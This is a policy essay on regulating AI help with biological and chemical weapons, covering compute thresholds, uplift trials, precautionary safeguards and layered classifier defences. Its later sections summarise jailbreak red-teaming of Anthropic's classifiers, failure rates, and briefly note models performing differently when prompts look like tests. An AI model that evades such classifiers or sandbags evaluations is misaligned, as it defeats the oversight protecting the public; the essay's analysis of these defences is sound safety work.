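Anthropic's list of risks includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Anthropic says the list covers harms that are severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI models in the near term, and it expects the list to change.

The omission is easy to miss because Anthropic also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, which includes all four kinds of weapon. But the proposed duties to test models and publish the results cover only the shorter list. A developer would have to test whether its model helps people make pathogens, but not whether it helps them make nerve agents. If someone then killed 60 people with a nerve agent and the model had materially contributed, the company would have to report the incident, so the government would learn of the chemical risk only after the attack.

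Leaving out nuclear weapons is defensible because the material is so hard to get. Leaving out chemical weapons is harder to defend, because the definition Anthropic endorses starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, which a chemical attack could reach. The list seems designed for pandemics, while the harm threshold covers much smaller attacks. OpenAI's framework already puts biological and chemical capabilities under the same thresholds, so companies can evidently assess both.

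The omission could matter even in states with a broader law. Anthropic would let a strong federal law override state rules on functions such as catastrophic-risk testing. If Congress adopted both the short list and this form of preemption, states might no longer be able to require tests for chemical weapons. However, Anthropic also proposes that courts resolve doubts in favour of the states, which might preserve such requirements.

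### Three hypothetical developers

Suppose a company earns $600 million a year from AI and its largest model took 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is a fifth of the American threshold, so the state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not apply, however much the company earns. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, because both the model and the revenue are large enough. The model also exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so EU law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The company could contest this, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it would have to show from the model's capabilities that there is no such risk.

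A well-funded laboratory with few products might have a model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, $200 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in yearly AI spending. Under the state laws, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish and follow a safety framework. The EU rules would cover it regardless of its revenue or spending. Anthropic's proposal would also cover it if more than half of that spending went on research and development.

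Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company reaches $600 million in revenue and $6 billion in spending over three years, assuming all of the spending counts as development. That puts it in the middle tier, large but not very large. Even if it doubled its spending to $12 billion, it would stay there until its revenue passed $5 billion. This is a strange result for a safety law, because low revenue does not make a company's model any safer. The revenue test makes sense as protection for small firms, but a company that can spend billions on development does not need that protection. Anthropic's proposal to let either revenue or spending qualify a company fits the purpose better.

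The third developer trains a specialised biology model with 10²⁴ FLOP, one hundredth of the threshold in American laws. The model probably isn't a foundation model either, because it isn't designed for general use. It also falls below Anthropic's compute threshold. The Senate framework would have covered biology models, but this one would have been too small.

The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is much lower, about 10²³ FLOP, but Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that purely specialised systems, such as weather forecasters, do not count even above that level. The EU's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" and competence in a wide range of tasks. A biology model that only designs proteins would fall outside this definition, though a chatbot with extra training in biology might fall inside it.

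The result is different again for a product like GPT-Rosalind-6, which shares its weights with OpenAI's flagship. The American definitions count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so a frontier model is still covered after its developer turns it into a biology assistant. The law could therefore treat two tools that give biologists similar help quite differently, depending on whether the developer started from a frontier model or trained a small one from scratch.

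### How a compute threshold goes wrong

Compute is a popular test because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can measure the model's abilities, and an outsider can check it against records. The state laws can therefore cover a developer that has only begun to train a frontier model. Large training runs are also expensive, so the test excludes most small firms and hobbyists without a separate exemption.

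But the danger comes from what a model can do, and the amount of compute needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve. If a dangerous ability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement halves every h years, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 2×10²⁶ FLOP to give serious help with a biological weapon, and that the requirement halves every year. After one year the requirement is 10²⁶, so a model with the same ability no longer exceeds the American threshold. The requirement falls to 10²⁵ after about 4.3 years. A threshold ten times lower therefore covers such models for a little over three more halvings, which is 3.3 years in this example but only 1.7 if the requirement halves every six months.

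A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper and companies spend more, ordinary models pass a threshold that once marked the frontier. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of this "scope creep" in California. The problem is further along in Europe, where Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Digital Magazin cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama-3-405B, which puts this open-weight model above the EU threshold but below the American one, though it is now well behind the frontier.

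No single compute threshold can cover every dangerous model and exempt every harmless one, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Raising the threshold exempts more harmless models from duties that serve no purpose, but also exempts efficient models that have become dangerous. Lowering it covers those efficient models along with many harmless ones.

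Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, makes this worse. Suppose a company uses a model of 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train a student with 5×10²⁴ FLOP. The student takes one sixtieth of the computing to train and may keep much of the larger model's ability in one narrow field. The American definitions count the computing used for the original training run and later changes to a model, but do not explicitly include the computing used to generate the answers it learned from. So the student appears to fall outside them. If the company distils its own model, it remains a frontier developer because of the larger one, but its safety framework need not cover the student. A competitor that distils the model may have no duties at all.

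The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined frontier models to include both models above a compute threshold and models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The 2026 amendments brought the law closer to California's and removed distilled models from the definition. The EU guidelines treat smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge, but that status alone does not bring the stricter duties for systemic risk.

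Fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model raises a similar difficulty. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing. That definition covers the original developer but not someone who only adds a little training in biology, even though the resulting model may be more dangerous than the original.

Legislators know about some of these gaps. The findings of a separate Illinois bill state that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may later pose a catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. The Illinois General Assembly did not include these findings in SB 315.

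### Capability thresholds, designation and review

The obvious remedy is to define dangerous models by what they can do. Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold in future, because the computing needed for dangerous models may fall. EU law already has one in principle. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the regulator can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. Using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it has such capabilities.

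A capability threshold is hard to apply in practice because someone must test a model to learn whether the law requires testing it. Thousands of small models appear every year, and a developer that expects a bad result to bring heavy duties has a reason not to test. Testing methods are also unsettled, so two honest laboratories could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the threshold. Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a cheap screening test for models above a fairly low compute level and imposing the full duties only on those that show signs of dangerous capabilities. This would still miss models below that compute level.

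Regulators can cover those models through designation, which means adding a particular model to the list. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, even if the model has not passed 10²⁵ FLOP. If a distilled model turned out to be as capable as its teacher, the Commission could add it without waiting for a new law. Neither the American laws in the table nor the FRONTIER Act has an equivalent.

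But a regulator has to know about a model before designating it, and by then the model may be in wide use. Companies also dislike rules whose scope depends on an official's judgment. Published criteria and a right to appeal would limit that discretion. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which excludes the protein designer in the third example.

Most of the laws also provide for regular reviews, but in the American states these produce only advice, which takes effect only if the legislature acts. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's first report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If the required computing halved every year, as in the invented example, it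 would fall to a quarter of its starting level between the date the Illinois law takes effect and the state's first report.

The EU can move faster because the Commission can change the threshold itself. But Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. Yet the bill also tells the official to choose levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to consider improvements in training methods, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP became dangerous, the official could publish that conclusion but could not lower the threshold to cover it. The limit presumably protects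 small companies from an official who wants to extend the law without asking Congress. The bill already gives developers 180 days' notice of any change, and a longer notice period for reductions would protect them while still allowing reductions.

Training compute remains the best first filter, as long as a regulator can lower the threshold and designate exceptions below it. It is a poor filter for specialised biology models, whose danger depends on what they design and the data used to train them. Lowering the general threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP to catch one such model would also cover a great many harmless chatbots. Separate rules for biological design tools and their data would be more accurate and would place no burden on other developers.

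## Testing for uplift and deciding when a result requires action

Any rule that depends on a model's capabilities requires a way to test them. A developer can run a set of written questions in an afternoon, but these mostly measure what the model knows. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and a laboratory trial with human volunteers takes months.

### Question benchmarks

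A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring key. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark from the non-profit SecureBio, covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities (METR, 2026).

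The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts picked for their potential use in weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores for 13 models, ranging from 48.3% to 61%, compared with 31% for experts.

Benchmarks are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, so they show trends well, but they are much worse at showing danger. Once every model beats the experts, developers can no longer use a high score to tell which models need stronger safeguards. The questions also present a problem that has already been identified and described in technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and find words for it. The VCT scores for Beam also leave out 172 of 279 questions because they require images, yet the first sign of trouble in a laboratory is often something the worker sees.

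Newer benchmarks are closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets AI agents tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed experts. Its developers also had a model write and run a procedure that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI built it partly because benchmarks based on images from scientific papers may miss how ambiguous real results are. Neither benchmark can measure uplift, because neither compares people working with AI to people working without it. But if a robot does the physical work, the user's manual skill matters less, and a test of the agent alone becomes more informative.

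### Expert red teaming

In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model as an attacker would. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises what several of them told the New York Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot's answers included steps towards an attack that he had not thought to ask about. The chatbot's developer added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

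Red teaming cannot settle that disagreement, because it has no comparison group. Relman can tell a good answer from a bad one and knows what to ask next, so his session is weak evidence of what a novice would get from the same chatbot. It also doesn't show how far he would have got with a search engine. Red teaming is a good way to find holes in safeguards, and it can show that a model gives a certain kind of help at least once, but not how often that help would lead to success.

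### Planning trials

In a planning trial, researchers ask participants to write a plan for an attack, giving some of them a model and the internet and others only the internet. Experts then grade the plans, which nobody carries out, without knowing which participants had the model.

Early trials found little uplift. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared 15 teams using models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy. On a ten-point scale, the biologists gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25, so if the gains were real, the people with more training benefited more.

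Amazon ran the largest trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, with 527 participants who had limited training. Those in the biological scenario, for example, had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to obtain and move nuclear material.

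One group planned with a pre-release model from the start, and another planned without it. A third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise the plan on the second day. The researchers defined "material uplift" in advance. On at least one measure, such as accuracy, both new and revised plans had to show a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale.

Only radiological weapons met the rule, and biology showed the least uplift. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases they graded and 69% of the chemical ones. A test of instruction quality alone would have flagged all four kinds of weapon. After the first test, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

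Fixing the rule in advance prevents the developer from choosing a convenient measure after seeing the results. But the rule is better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting real gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comparisons of new plans and of revised plans each have a 60% chance of detecting a real gain. If the two are independent, the chance that both detect it is only 36%. The grades are also experts' guesses about whether a plan would work, because testing one would be unethical.

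Beam's developer ran a much smaller planning trial in 2026, with 20 people and the open-weight model Kimi K3 as the baseline. It found no significant difference, but with so few people, only a very large gain would have been significant.

### Novices at a computer

Some of the work of developing a biological weapon is done on a computer, where researchers can check the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks. Ten participants with no scientific background answered written questions, and 47 others with some programming experience did longer coding tasks.

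The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p) and p is the chance of a correct answer. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it.

The novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, including the VCT. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The comparison between the two groups of novices is fairer, and the gap there is large.

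AI did not help novices with every task. On a long virology design task, they scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, so they didn't need to search for it, which AI might have helped with. Participants were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely certain, their answers scored about 45% on average. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could waste weeks, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer will act on it.

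### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

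The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI did not help. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the rate without AI. The trial team acknowledges in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with about 6% succeeding, one or two participants can change the result. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three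 quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had expected much higher success rates than they saw, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, raising that chance to 80% would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

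Most participants who did not finish the whole sequence still got through part of it, so the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this model, the chance that AI helps at all is about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing that successes were rare, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

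The same model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate for the whole core sequence by only 1.3. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 on each of three successive tasks, and success on each were independent, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.4³, or about 2.7. The estimated gain was presumably smaller because the few people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others.

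The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the same people appear at every step, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be.

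I think mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little with this work, but did not make them five or ten times better at it.

The trial supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, so its results are weak evidence of anyone's chance of completing an attack.

More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on practical skill. This fits the warning by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. Some barrier remained, though, because more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the full sequence.

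### Evidence from 2026 models

Wrong advice was part of that barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported that the models had frequently given incorrect advice in their conversations with participants, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice held the novices back in 2025, a better model could remove that obstacle without the novices becoming any more skilled.

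This is a good reason to repeat the trial, but it cannot replace a trial, because a correct answer helps only a person who asks the right question and carries out the advice properly. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Developers have tested people with more training, but only on written tasks. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which had 33 participants, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. An earlier Anthropic trial, of Claude Opus 4.5, found that AI nearly doubled experts' scores on a task about reconstructing a virus. These results suggest that trained people already get substantial help with planning. No public trial shows whether AI also helps them in the laboratory,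 which is a serious gap.

### Chemical weapons

The public evidence on chemical weapons is very limited. The laboratory trials all concern biology, and most of the chemical results come from multiple-choice questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that every frontier model it tested beat human experts on such questions, and concluded that models could effectively lower the barriers to chemical weapons. The scores do not support so strong a conclusion, because choosing the right answer from a list is very different from safely making a toxic chemical. Beam's developer also judged chemical risk by a multiple-choice test.

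Amazon's planning trial is the best public evidence on chemical uplift, but its results are ambiguous. The model did not improve the technical parts of the chemical plans, but it did improve some of the non-scientific parts when participants revised them. One trial of one model isn't enough to conclude that chemical risk is low. Developers who apply a single threshold to chemical and biological weapons are therefore largely using evidence about biological weapons to make decisions about chemical ones.

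### Why a reassuring result may be wrong

A test can miss an ability that the model has if participants are bad at elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. Novices often are. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. In the computer-based study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology benchmark, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. An attacker with months to practise might get much more out of the same model.

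Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 45% if refusals count as wrong and 75% if the developer leaves them out. *ABC-Bench* leaves them out, while the computer-based study scored them as zero when it tested models alone on the long virology task. The higher score is a better guide to what an attacker could get after breaking the safeguards, or from a version without them.

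A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. If it gives weaker answers or refuses more often in tests, the developer will underestimate what it can do in ordinary use. This is less likely in trials with people, because a novice's messy questions over several weeks look more like real use than a benchmark does. Developers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real conversations.

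Secrecy makes these errors harder for outsiders to find. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published attack plan could help an attacker and published test questions soon lose their value. In the computer-based study, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. But developers withhold more than they need to. Amazon's researchers cite a review, STREAM, which found that no single model report met its standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A developer can safely publish the number of participants, the baseline, the range of uncertainty and how it treated refusals, and show the dangerous material only to an independent evaluator with security clearance.

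### From a result to a safeguard

Companies connect test results to action through if-then commitments, which specify the safeguards a developer will apply if a model reaches a given ability. They do this to settle the response before a valuable product is waiting for release.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, which covers help for novices with known threats. At its Critical level, which covers highly dangerous new threats, it also requires them during development. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. Google DeepMind has a "critical capability level" for models whose help to actors with low to medium resources would add severe expected harm, and an earlier alert threshold that gives it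 time to prepare.

None of these definitions specifies how large an uplift has to be. One possible guide is the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. But forecasters had also expected AI to raise completion in the original trial from 12% to 27%, so their estimate is weak support for any particular threshold.

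### When a developer cannot rule out the threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for requiring them, but it could no longer rule that out. Its own trials had found notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon, although such trials had only about eight to ten participants. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

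This is precautionary activation, and the laboratory trial shows why it makes sense. The trial found "no significant uplift", but the interval for a typical task runs up to 2.62, so the data do not rule out a doubling. A developer whose threshold was a doubling could truthfully report both. Waiting for a clearer answer also takes time, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the trial was still running.

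The decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, B the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth applying when

q × B > C

If the safeguards would prevent $1 billion in expected harm a year and cost $50 million, a developer should apply them once q, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, exceeds 5%. That is far below the 50% needed to say that the model has probably crossed it.

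The burden of proof also affects how well companies test. If developers must add safeguards only after a test proves uplift, they benefit from running a small, careless trial, because it will probably find nothing significant. Requiring safeguards until a test rules uplift out gives developers a reason to run a better trial, since a careless one would leave them with the extra expense of the safeguards.

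But a developer that has already applied the safeguards may lose interest in finding out whether it needed them. If it does, legitimate biologists will face refusals indefinitely, and nobody will learn how dangerous the model was. A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution should therefore have to report better evidence by a set date.

### The Mythos 5 decision

The higher thresholds are harder to apply. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a document on a model's abilities and tests) covering Claude Mythos 5. The company said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

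Both statements can be true. Mythos 5 might help a capable group make a known weapon without helping it invent a new one. It might save the group a year of work on something the group could already do. Or it might multiply the group's chance of developing a novel weapon but still leave that chance very small.

Even so, the case exposes a gap between CB-1, which covers people with basic training and known weapons, and CB-2, which covers novel weapons. A skilled group that gets significant help with a known weapon falls between the two, and also between OpenAI's High and Critical levels. The safeguards for the lower level still apply to that group, but if a developer designed them to stop novices, they may not stop people with money, expertise and time. An intermediate threshold for expert groups and known mass-casualty weapons would close the gap.

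Anthropic may well have applied its own definition correctly, but outsiders have to take its word for the most important part of the judgment, and a company that finds that a model has crossed its threshold may have to delay or restrict a valuable product.

### Who should decide

The developer should be the first to judge whether a result requires action, because it knows the model best and can act immediately, but it should not have the final say in a disputed case. An independent evaluator that can see the withheld results should review the decision and publish its reasons, including any disagreement with the developer. Government specialists should contribute what they know about real attackers, whatever powers the law gives them over release.

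A testing body's independence also depends on who funds it. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could become suitable for such tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two thirds of that money could therefore come from companies whose models the lab might judge. A fixed levy on all large developers would be safer, because no company could withdraw its share after an unwelcome result.

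Once credible evidence suggests that a model is close to a threshold, the burden of proof should fall on the developer. The people who would suffer from a mistaken release have no access to the model or the tests, so they cannot be expected to prove the danger. A temporary restriction should be allowed if the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A lasting restriction can do much more harm, including the loss of useful research, so it should require the evaluator to find that the danger is more likely than the developer claims and serious enough to justify the restriction.

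In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors would have been enough to start such a review. The company would have had to show which actors and weapons it meant, how large the uplift was, and why that uplift fell short of CB-2. Any temporary restriction could have covered only advanced biology and chemistry, so most customers would hardly have noticed it.

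## Safeguards on models that companies host

Most people use a frontier model over the internet, and the model runs on computers that its developer controls. The developer can therefore check each request, stop an answer halfway through and close an account. These safeguards work only while nobody else holds the model weights.

### Where each layer acts

Before training a model, a developer can remove documents about weapons from the training data. A model that wasn't trained on a procedure can't recite it, however the user asks. But vaccine researchers read many of the same papers that a weapon maker would want. Filtering leaves this material out for every user, and a company can't restore it for one vetted scientist without training another version of the model. A model that can search the web or open uploaded files may also find the missing material there. Data filtering therefore suits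 narrow topics with few legitimate uses much better than virology as a whole.

Next, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. This works reasonably well against people who ask openly, but much less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude on jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons information. With no protection beyond its training, Claude refused only 14% of them.

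The next layer is classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began with written rules on what to allow and what to block. The rules allow an explanation of school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. They then used a language model to generate many harmless and harmful examples from these rules, and trained the classifiers on them. The classifier that checks answers updates its score with each new word or part of a word, so it can cut off an answer that starts harmlessly and turns dangerous.

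Companies can run slower, more thorough checks after the user has received the answer, because nobody is waiting for a reply. In Anthropic's October 2024 plan for this stage, which it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026), a model that uses little compute scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. If the company finds a new jailbreak, it retrains its classifiers, and human reviewers handle the difficult cases. Monitoring a whole account can also reveal a project that someone has spread over weeks of ordinary-looking questions.

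The company can then ban the account or refer the case to the authorities. A ban does little to stop a determined user who can open another account. A referral can lead to a search or an arrest, which no company can carry out, but if the company is wrong, it exposes an innocent scientist to much greater harm than a ban would.

Trusted access loosens the safeguards for vetted users, so that people who need the model for medical research can still use it when the public is blocked. Anthropic planned to judge both how trustworthy an applicant is and how beneficial the proposed use would be. The company now sells one model in two forms. Its system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as another configuration of the same model. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations.

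### What the classifiers achieve

In tests by Sharma and colleagues, adding classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that got through from 86% to under 5%. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The team also invited 405 people to attack a classifier-protected model, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field. But they were attacking an early prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the later version. The 95% and 0.38-point figures come from the later version, which faced only automated attacks in this study. The study therefore doesn't show that one system withstood thousands of hours of human attack while rarely refusing harmless requests.

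Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They compared four designs, again at Anthropic, and paid people to attack each one. They counted a serious failure when one jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight questions about CBRN weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious failures found | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost compared with the oldest design | Share of real traffic refused |
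|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| The same, with a probe as the cheap stage | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

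The probe in the newest design is a small classifier that reuses calculations the main model makes while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The newest design as a whole adds 3.5% as much computing as the oldest design did. If the oldest added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the newest would add less than 1%.

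The newest design's clearest improvement is its lower cost. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker than the table makes it look, because testers found only one failure in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's failure rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the third design's rate, that chance is almost 50%. The drop in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier study's 0.38%, but the rate for their own version of the older design was only 0.073%.

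The failure rate per attempt is also a poor measure of how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. The single failure in the newest design took 30 hours to find. Someone prepared to spend months on a weapon can spend 30 hours on a jailbreak and then reuse it. Outside experts still find failures, and with substantial effort some found universal jailbreaks for the third design that the paid testers had missed.

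A successful jailbreak can still make a model's answers less accurate. On a set of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. A novice would struggle to notice the additional mistakes. However, the large difference between the two jailbreak scores suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

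All these figures come from Anthropic, which designed both the product and the tests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic's checks for jailbreaks. Filtering by topic probably sends more legitimate biology conversations to the second stage, but it depends less on recognising jailbreaks.

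### When layers fail together

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of dangerous attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attempts, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Even a small shared weakness matters a great deal. If 2% of attempts beat every layer for the same reason, the total cannot fall below 2%, which is twenty times the figure for independent layers.

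Classifiers are hard to make independent when one company trains them all on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an ordinary classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an ordinary classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary ones. Layers that use different information should do better still. For example, a check on a customer's identity doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt, so a jailbreak that fools a classifier doesn't affect it.

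A developer that multiplies three separate 10% figures to claim 0.1% has therefore assumed that the layers fail independently, which is what it needs to show. It should test all the layers together, which can reveal errors that a test of the classifier alone would miss. In the 2025 study, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it.

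### One million false alarms

Attackers are extremely rare among a chatbot's users, so most of the alarms from even an accurate classifier are false. If 100 out of one billion conversations with a model are malicious, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces about one million false alarms. If it catches 95 of the malicious conversations, only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 80,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 40 people.

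A second check can reduce the false alarms to a manageable number. If it confirms only 1% of the false alarms and keeps 90 of the real ones, about 10,000 false alarms remain, and one alarm in 112 is real. That is still far too weak a basis for reporting someone to the police. A company can reasonably refuse to answer on slight suspicion, because the user loses little, but it needs more evidence to ban the user and much more to report them.

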